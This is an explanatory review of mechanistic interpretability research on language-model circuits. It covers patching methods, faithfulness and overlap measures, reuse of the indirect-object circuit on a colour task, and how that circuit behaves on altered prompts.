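# Testing whether interpretability circuits generalize across tasks and prompt formats

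## Circuits and the measures used to compare them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Much of the work on language models takes one narrow task, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looks for the few parts of the model that contribute most to its performance on that task. Researchers call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. They usually search for circuits using sentences that a program generates from a handful of templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. A circuit found this way may not explain the model's behaviour on other wordings or related tasks.

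Testing whether a circuit generalizes requires a way to tell whether two circuits are alike, or whether one circuit works across tasks or prompt formats. Two measures are common, but they can disagree and both are noisy.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts out as a representation of the token and its place in the text. Components arranged in layers read from the stream and add their outputs back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into logits.

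The components are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. It forms a "query" at one position, compares it with a "key" at each position up to that point, and copies information mostly from where the match is best. An MLP layer transforms the stream at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

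Since all components add to the same stream, a later component can read what any earlier one wrote. Each such connection is an edge, and the components and edges together form a graph of the whole computation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small subgraph that is supposed to account for the model's behaviour on a task.

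### Patching

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model's answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To find the components responsible, researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs only in the detail of interest. Hanna and colleagues changed the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", so that no name occurs twice and nothing in the prompt favors Mary over John. On their prompts, the mean logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03. Patching then runs the model three times, first on the clean prompt, next on the corrupted prompt to store its activations, and finally on the clean prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its corrupted value. A large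 drop in the logit difference means that the component carried information the answer depends on. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run instead shows whether the component is enough to restore the answer.

Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and call for a name at the end, so patching does not reveal the parts of the model that handle those shared features. An IOI circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, given that it will produce a name.

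Ablation applies the same idea in bulk: one removes a component's or an edge's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its corrupted value. Testing tens of thousands of edges singly is slow, and most recent studies estimate the effects instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores an edge from component u to component v as

score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

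which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges at once. The estimate fails where the gradient happens to be flat at the clean prompt, even though the edge has a real effect. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over a few steps between the corrupted and the clean input. With either method the researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores and calls the result the circuit.

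### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit came from slower work by hand. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated IOI prompts from 15 templates. Over 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The team started at the output and worked backwards, using a form of patching that changes only what one head passes directly to another. They proposed that the model carries out a three-step algorithm:

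1. Identify all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it appeared before. Induction heads, better known for continuing repeated sequences, produce the same signal by another route, with the help of previous token heads. At the end of the sentence, four inhibition heads (the paper's "S-inhibition heads") pick up this signal and write it into the queries of the mover heads ("name movers"). The mover heads then attend less to John and mostly to Mary, and copy her name into the prediction. When Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately, the input name was among the top five output tokens of each of the three mover heads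 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads write both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. This matters when the word order changes.

Two classes of heads fit the algorithm less neatly. Negative mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup mover heads do little until the regular mover heads are removed, then take over from them, so knocking out all three regular heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Such redundancy complicates every method in this field, because a component can matter a good deal and still show no effect when it alone is removed.

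With every other head ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is good evidence for the circuit, but with some qualifications that bear on generality. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so the score does not identify a unique set of heads. When the team searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. They also left all MLP layers running, though the model cannot do the task with every MLP layer after the first knocked out. And they replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts from the same template, which gives the circuit any information that is constant within a template. The 87% therefore measures how well these heads choose between names inside a sentence template that the rest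 of the model has already processed.

### Faithfulness, transfer and overlap

Later studies put such scores on a common scale. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the usual definition:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model, and "empty" the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the ablated model.

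The score can fall outside that range. With the figures above, 3.80 for the full model and 0.03 for the corrupted baseline, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 has a faithfulness of 0.79. If the circuit leaves out the negative mover heads and reaches 4.50, its faithfulness is 1.19. It then outperforms the model, which makes it a worse description of the model. A circuit that favours John, with a logit difference of −1.00, scores −0.27. The ratio also becomes erratic when its denominator is small. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that extremely poor scores on single prompts tend to occur where the full model's preference is weak, and they attribute these scores more to how faithfulness is defined than to the circuits.

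A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies select individual edges but then test the circuit with all outgoing edges of every component that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the selected edges and found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

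Transfer is the faithfulness of a circuit found on one task or variant when it is run on another. A low transfer score could simply mean that no circuit of that size does well on the second variant. Rai and colleagues therefore subtract the transfer score from the score of the circuit found on the second variant itself, and count a failure only when the shortfall exceeds the variation they get from resampling the test prompts. A circuit found on variant A may transfer to variant B even if the circuit found on B does not transfer to A.

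Overlap compares circuits as lists of parts and doesn't require running the model again. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two circuits combined. If two circuits of 10 edges each share 5, their index is 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared. Some overlap is expected by chance. Two random circuits that each hold 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, about 1,625, would share about 81 edges out of some 3,170, an index of about 0.03. The index expected by chance is far higher for components, because the model has only 156 of them and most circuits contain a good number. Among the nine tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared, every pair of circuits had a component overlap of at least about 0.25, while the edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

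### Where the two measures part

Overlap takes little compute to measure, but it does not reliably predict faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit. This EAP circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for "greater-than", a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later year, reached 51%.

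A circuit can include nearly all the right attention heads and still lack an essential connection. In a subject–verb agreement task, the EAP circuits omitted the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. At around 250 edges, they overlapped more with the circuit found by activation patching than the EAP-IG circuits did, but performed far worse.

Overlap and faithfulness are more closely related across tasks. Over all pairs of the nine tasks, faithfulness on the other task had a correlation of 0.86 with component overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Much of this correlation comes from circuits that share almost nothing and, as expected, do not transfer, and from near-identical circuits that do. Between these extremes, overlap predicts transfer poorly. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country have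 a component overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals while the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on categories. Overlap is symmetric, so it cannot capture this difference. Hanna and colleagues attribute the difference to the category circuit being much larger, so reports of transfer scores should include circuit size.

Low overlap can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a sequence of tokens begins to repeat and the model must supply the token that came next the first time. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only in circuits for one frequency band also helped on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The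 researchers conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. They did not look for differences at single token positions or inside components, where specialisation might still exist.

### How much circuits vary with nothing changed

If an algorithm picks among interchangeable subgraphs, two runs on the *same* task will also differ, and a comparison between tasks has to exceed that difference before it means anything. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured it. They ran EAP-IG on three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter) and three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than). In one condition they made 100 bootstrap datasets, each a random draw with replacement from the original prompts, and found a new circuit on each. In the others they generated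 fresh datasets of the same kind or paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 under bootstrap resampling, 0.790 on fresh datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. The averages hide a wide spread:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
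| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes a circuit more than rewording them does. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as a sign that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more stable. There may be a simpler explanation, because the bootstrap and fresh-dataset conditions probably differ in more than how the prompts were drawn. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from fresh datasets disagreed on only 15%. The paraphrase figure is also in dispute, since Wu and colleagues find that different templates activate different circuits.

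Changes in the method reduced overlap more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven settings of the EAP family with a "median" circuit. One setting gave an overlap of 0.086 on greater-than, and another gave 0.071 on IOI, which they describe as almost disjoint and negligible. But these circuits have only 3 to 33 edges. Two circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share one edge have an overlap of 0.071, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 28-edge one has an overlap of only 0.36. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more. The result therefore shows that settings can determine which circuit is found, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the model well.

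Some of the noise can be removed. Wu and colleagues changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients, and the overlap between circuits found on resampled datasets was higher than before or about equal. The circuits also reflect more than noise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation, the metric, the prompts and other defensible choices, and reports an instability of 0.2746 for circuits of a fixed size, against 0.4230 for random circuits of that size.

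Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples to be called stable. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 when they share about 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations in the table, only agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, so even IOI in GPT-2 small, the field's most popular example, falls short. A fixed threshold is less useful than a baseline from the same experiment. Bootstrap circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small overlap by 0.67 on average, so an overlap of 0.65 between the circuits for two different variants in that set-up would be hardly any evidence of a difference.

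### Four meanings of "the circuit generalizes"

The claim that a circuit generalizes can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The first claim is that the same components are involved. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick made this kind of claim when they found that many of the IOI heads are also used in a task about the colours of objects. It is the easiest claim to support because component overlap is high by default.

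A stricter claim is that the circuits share the same edges, meaning that their components also pass information to each other along the same routes. Noise in edge selection affects this claim most, so low edge overlap is weak evidence against it unless repeated runs on one dataset produce much higher overlap.

The same path through a model may carry different signals on different prompts. A signal here is what one component writes to a few dimensions of the residual stream and a later head reads. For example, an inhibition head might pass on the position of a repeated name in one template and the name itself in another, and counting heads or edges would not reveal the difference. Testing for a shared signal requires patching the activation from one kind of prompt into the other.

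Last, the model may follow the same algorithm, whichever parts carry it out. This can be true when the other three are not. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others in which the algorithm for IOI stayed stable over training while individual heads changed. The algorithm can also differ when the list of heads looks the same. Researchers can use an algorithm to predict what the model will do on prompts they didn't use to find it. For instance, the three steps for IOI leave no name to output if Mary also occurs twice.

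## The indirect-object circuit reused to name an object's colour

If every task had its own circuit, researchers would need to find one for each thing a model can do, and the whole collection would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether a GPT-2 model also uses its IOI circuit for a task that looks quite different.

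### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

The second task, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of one in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one, for example "On the table, there is a green mug, a red ball, and a black pen. What color is the ball?" A solved example of the same kind comes first, so that the model replies with a colour. The team generated 1,000 prompts from 17 objects and eight colours, plus 1,000 variations that differ only in the object asked about. They also used 1,000 IOI prompts.

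GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects, so the team studied both circuits in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. On every IOI prompt, this model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. On Colored Objects, it always answers with one of the three candidate colours but is correct only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The team first had to find the IOI circuit again in this larger model. For both tasks they used path patching, the method by which Wang and colleagues had found the original circuit. It needs two prompts, A and B, that differ in one detail, and four runs:

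1. Run the model on A and store its activations.
2. Run it on B and store those too.
3. Run B again, but replace the output of one head, the sender, with its value from A. Hold the other heads at their B values so that the change cannot spread through them. Let only the receiver, such as the query of a later head, respond to the change.
4. Run B once more with the receiver's new value in place, and measure the change in the logit difference.

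The logits were the first receiver, and the heads found in each round became the receivers in the next. The MLP layers recomputed their outputs throughout, so the circuits contain only attention heads.

### Where the circuits match

In the table, 15.14 means head 14 in layer 15.

| Stage | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate token and induction heads, such as 7.2 and 9.9 | Largely the same heads |
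| Steer the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads, such as 15.14, 16.15 and 18.5 | Largely the same heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Almost no effect |

(An appendix to the study lists the third inhibition head as 13.14.)

The circuits are most alike at the beginning and the end. Mostly the same early heads respond to the repeated "ball" in the question and to the second "John" in IOI. The same mover heads also do most of the copying in both tasks. But head 15.14 matters most in Colored Objects, where it accounts for 28% of the logit difference, while head 18.5 is much more important in IOI.

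In the middle stage, IOI's inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated word, which is the wrong answer, whereas the content gatherer heads in Colored Objects direct the mover heads toward the answer that the repeated word identifies. The content gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, mainly to the object's name and the word "color". When Merullo and colleagues blocked this attention, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Blocking the same attention in three random heads from these layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking attention to only the object's name also reduced the model to guessing, while blocking attention to only "color" did not reduce accuracy.

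The inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they don't help. They attend to all three colours and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Patching them improves the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover head, which has the largest direct effect of any head on IOI in this model, contributes only about 1% here and attends mostly to the first token of the prompt.

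The team calls the two processes "remarkably similar", which fairly describes how the model detects repeats and copies answers. But the step that determines which word to copy works in opposite directions in the two tasks and uses different heads, so the IOI circuit alone would not have explained how the model chooses a colour.

### What the 78% counts

The team kept the top 2% of heads at each round of patching and found that the circuits share "25/32, or 78%" of their heads. Four heads appear only in the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover head), and three content gatherer heads appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. These seven plus the 25 shared heads make 32, so the 78% is a Jaccard index. The shared heads make up 25 of the 29 heads in the IOI circuit (86%) and 25 of the 28 in the Colored Objects circuit (89%).

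Chance cannot explain this overlap, because two random sets of 29 and 28 heads, out of the model's 384, would share only about two. But some heads may be useful for almost any task, so Merullo and colleagues also traced circuits for two other tasks for comparison, with 200 prompts each. Of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit, three (17%) also appear in the IOI circuit and four (22%) in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for World Capitals, with prompts such as "The capital of France is", has 16 components, and four of them (25%), all mover heads, appear in both main circuits.

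These percentages are shares of one circuit, so they should be compared with 86–89% rather than 78%. They are also low partly because nine of the 18 greater-than components and nine of the 16 World Capitals components are MLP layers, which the other two circuits exclude by design. If only heads are counted, the shares rise to 33% and 44% for greater-than and 57% for World Capitals. IOI and Colored Objects are still much more alike than the other pairs, but the contrast is smaller than in the published figures.

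### Repairing the colour circuit

The team also tested whether the inhibition heads would help with Colored Objects if they attended to the right places. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they intervened on only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they intervened on only the negative mover head.

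The accuracy gain is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because the researchers had to use knowledge of which colours were wrong to set the heads' attention. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the two wrong colours is almost certain to favour the right one. Inhibition head 12.3 also directly lowers the scores of those colours, though not by enough to explain the improvement.

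The changes in the mover heads are better evidence, because these heads come later in the model and the team did not set their attention. If the inhibition heads steer them as they do in IOI, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right one rose by 2.7%. To make the comparison fair, the team measured the drop only on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly without the intervention. The mover heads also contributed about three times as much to the right answer as before. Those that had contributed most beforehand tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

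This suggests that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names, but the evidence above is that the model doesn't normally make much use of it to answer questions about colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. The repair experiment lacks a control in which other heads from the same layers are forced to attend to the wrong colours.

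### The choice of task and the size of the model

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they had been studying it for earlier work and noticed that, like IOI, it requires choosing one item from a list of candidates. The study therefore shows that two different-looking tasks can share most of their heads, but not how often this happens. They acknowledge that the field has no settled rule for which components belong in a circuit, which makes any exact overlap figure somewhat arbitrary.

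The overlap shrinks in larger models. A preliminary analysis compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Part of the decline may come from the cutoff, because ten heads are 1.4% of the heads in GPT-2 Large but 0.8% in GPT-2 XL. The heads' functions were more stable. All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large are mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten IOI heads also act as mover heads on Colored Objects, and a fifth acts as a negative mover head on both tasks. The team suggests that larger models have more paths for the same computation. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a similar pattern across six instruction-following tasks, which share a general organisation but few of their most important heads and neurons.

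*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, studied GPT-2 small's inhibition heads on a "laundry list" task. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they do to the repeated name in IOI. Setting the heads' outputs according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. This intervention also relies on knowing the answer, and the researchers designed the task to activate these heads. Stronger evidence comes from ordinary web text, where the inhibition heads were mainly active in lists and other places where a writer would avoid repetition.

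### Reuse in larger models

The most thorough test of reuse between tasks in a large model involves different heads. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues studied how Llama-70B finds items in a list that meet a criterion, such as being a fruit. They took the queries of selected heads from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt with a new list and a request for a vehicle. If the heads carry the criterion, the model should now choose the fruit in the new list. It did so 86% of the time with 79 "filter heads", less than 2% of the model's heads. The same heads worked nearly as well for finding people by profession (84%), less well by nationality (50%), and hardly at all for finding words that rhyme (4%).

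The team then tried six tasks that all begin with such a search but require different answers. Heads found on one selection task generally worked on the others, with success rates of at least 70%, except that heads found on the multiple-choice version transferred less well. Heads found on the selection tasks failed at counting, while the counting heads partly worked for selection. The team also ablated each task's filter heads and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads, using only prompts that the intact model answered correctly:

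| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select an item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select an item, multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

This is stronger evidence than an overlap figure because it includes a control for general damage to the model and shows where reuse stops. All six tasks involve filtering by design, yet the model can count matches or check whether there is one largely without these heads. Tasks that shared heads also did not always share a signal. The heads for selecting the first or last match overlapped with those for the other selection tasks, but the criterion transferred poorly to or from these two tasks, possibly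 because it was mixed with information about which match to choose. When the question came before the list, inserting the criterion had almost no effect, because the model mostly marked each matching item as it read the list and looked up the marks at the end.

Other studies have found a mixture of shared and specialised heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined a common error in which Llama-3.1-8B becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China after reading that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. For each of 19 relations, such as country to capital, they searched for 80 heads whose removal reduces this error. Each set worked best on its own relation, but a single set found on a mixture of relations was slightly more effective on average than the specialised sets. Removing heads that rarely turned up in the searches had almost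 no effect. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested transfer from artificial prompts to natural language. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of repeated symbols, then ablated them on a task where the model must identify which of two claims more reports support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

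### Whether shared components mean a shared method

Two tasks may share components only because every task needs them. Li and Subramani (2026) raised this objection to the 78% figure in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and tested it on six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks included IOI, addition, science questions and a multiple-choice question about colours. With EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different method for scoring components, the gap was 5.4 points. Under EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, higher than the 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task.

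MLP layers account for much of this. Of the 17 components that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 are MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP layers, so ablating one task's circuit is nearly the same intervention as ablating another's. The objection therefore applies less directly to the GPT-2 Medium result, which counts only attention heads and includes two contrasting tasks. Still, Merullo and colleagues did not test whether removing the 25 shared heads also impairs performance on unrelated tasks, and the mover heads that reappear in World Capitals suggest that some of the shared heads are general-purpose.

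Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual MLP neurons distinguished between tasks better than circuits made of heads and MLP layers. Ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 27–29 points more than ablating another task's. But a neuron circuit describes any one task poorly, because the important neurons vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons important for a given prompt were also important for at least half of the prompts in the same task, compared with 78–89% of heads and MLP layers.

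A shared head can also have different effects in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models identical facts about the links between three points and changed only the question, asking either whether A reaches C through B or whether A links directly to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same small change to one head had more than twice as much effect on a later head under the direct-link question as under the path question, and its effect on another head changed sign. In four larger models, the way components influenced each other changed more between the questions than their importance for the answer did. The difference, measured as an angle between the two patterns, ranged from 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B to less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B. The experiment followed only three heads and one later point in each model. *Shared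 Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also reports that a head used in several tasks often produces a different output in each.

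## The indirect-object circuit on changed prompts

GPT-2 small can complete IOI sentences in many wordings, so a circuit that explains the task should still work when the prompt changes. Two studies tested this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) found that the model uses the same components on altered prompts and adds only a few connections, even where the published algorithm gives no answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) found that swapping the two names at the start of the sentence is enough to produce a different circuit.

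### Prompts that repeat both names

The published algorithm works only if the right answer occurs once in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues broke this condition with two variants. In DoubleIO the right answer (the indirect object, or IO) occurs twice, and in TripleIO it occurs three times. Prompts of the three kinds look like this:

- **Base:** When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to
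- **DoubleIO:** John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to
- **TripleIO:** John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. Mary sat down. John gave a drink to

The correct answer is "Mary" each time, but on the two variants the algorithm removes both names and has nothing left to output. A model that followed it exactly would have a logit difference of about zero between John and Mary.

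Wang and colleagues had already used similar prompts to try to make the model fail. Adding a sentence about Mary cut the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead raised the logit difference slightly, to 3.64, so the extra length does not explain the drop. The second "Mary" interferes, as the algorithm predicts, but the model still gets most of these prompts right. Wang and colleagues left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts to future work.

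Nainani and colleagues ran both the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's score divided by the model's, without correcting for the score of a fully ablated model. The model's tendency to predict "Mary" weakens with each repetition of her name, while the circuit's barely changes. On TripleIO, the circuit scores more than two and a half times as high as the full model.

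### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high scores to an effect they call S2 Hacking. S2 is the usual label for the second mention of the subject (here, the second "John"). The effect comes from how researchers run a circuit on its own.

Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies where each head operates as well as which heads belong. The duplicate token and induction heads count only at the second "John", and the inhibition and mover heads only at the end of the prompt. Everywhere else, the test replaces a head's output with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. On base prompts this does no harm, because John is the only repeated name. On DoubleIO it changes the problem:

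1. In the full model, early heads such as duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 can mark both the second "John" and the second "Mary" as repeats.
2. When the circuit runs alone, these heads keep their real output only at the second "John". The ablation wipes out the mark on the second "Mary".
3. Inhibition heads such as 8.6 look back from the end of the prompt for a repeated name. In the full model they attend to both repeats, as Wang and colleagues had noticed. In the circuit they find only John.
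4. They therefore steer the mover heads away from John alone, and the mover heads copy "Mary".

In effect, the ablation turns a DoubleIO prompt back into a base prompt. The algorithm works again because the remaining heads detect only one repeated name. But the researcher supplies part of the answer by choosing which repeated name they detect, since that choice requires knowing that John is giving the drink, which the model is supposed to work out.

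S2 Hacking therefore explains why the circuit succeeds on these prompts, but not why the full model does. In the full model, the second "Mary" keeps its mark, and something still makes the model favour "Mary". The problem also depends on tying heads to positions. Many automated methods keep or remove an edge at all positions at once, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did in their copying experiments. Such a circuit would also keep the mark on the second "Mary", but would be less specific about where each step happens.

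### Circuits found on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each variant. The base circuit has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130. All three contain the same components. The edge overlap with the base circuit is 92% for DoubleIO (110/120) and 85% for TripleIO (110/130), which is consistent with the variants keeping all 110 base edges and adding 10 and 20 more, respectively.

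These larger circuits have a faithfulness of 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO, equivalent to logit differences of about 1.62 and 0.95. Adding a few input edges therefore moves the circuit's logit difference from well above the model's to somewhat below it. This fits the S2 Hacking explanation, in which the original circuit outperformed the model because it lacked the connections that let the second "Mary" interfere.

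Nainani and colleagues' conclusion that the circuit generalizes "surprisingly well" is fair for components, and the edge overlap is also high. It is higher than the 0.67 that Méloux and colleagues measured between IOI circuits from resampled prompts, although they used a different search method, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the faithfulness scores do not support the same conclusion about the original circuit. It scores 2.586 on TripleIO, which is further from a match than 0 would be, so a circuit with no preference between the names would describe the model's behaviour better.

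### One circuit for each prompt

Nainani and colleagues averaged over prompts of each kind, but Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt. They used ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), a method for identifying why each attention head attends where it does.

Before normalization, the attention that position d pays to position s is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

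where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions, up to 64 per head in GPT-2 small:

Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each pair works like a channel. If an earlier component writes along u_k at position d, and the stream at position s contains v_k, the head attends more from d to s. The tracing then goes as follows:

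1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. For each head among them, pick out the pairs of positions with unusually high attention.
2. Split the stream at one end of the pair into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output by channel. Every piece is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.
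4. Add the removed signals to the circuit, along with the components that wrote them. Repeat the process for any of those components that are attention heads.

For English IOI the threshold is 2.5 times the weight a position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The procedure needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompts, which makes it practical to trace thousands of circuits. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold by a rule of thumb and that the tracing stops at MLP layers, so it does not show what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

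### Name order and wording

Franco and colleagues used the same 15 templates as Wang and colleagues, each with the opening names in two orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary (A) and the repeated subject is John (B), so the order is ABBA, counting the missing last word. Starting with "When John and Mary" makes it BABA. The team used 100 prompts for each combination of template and order, 3,000 in total, and traced those that each model answered correctly.

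They recorded each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the channel it uses, and computed the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between each pair of circuits. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

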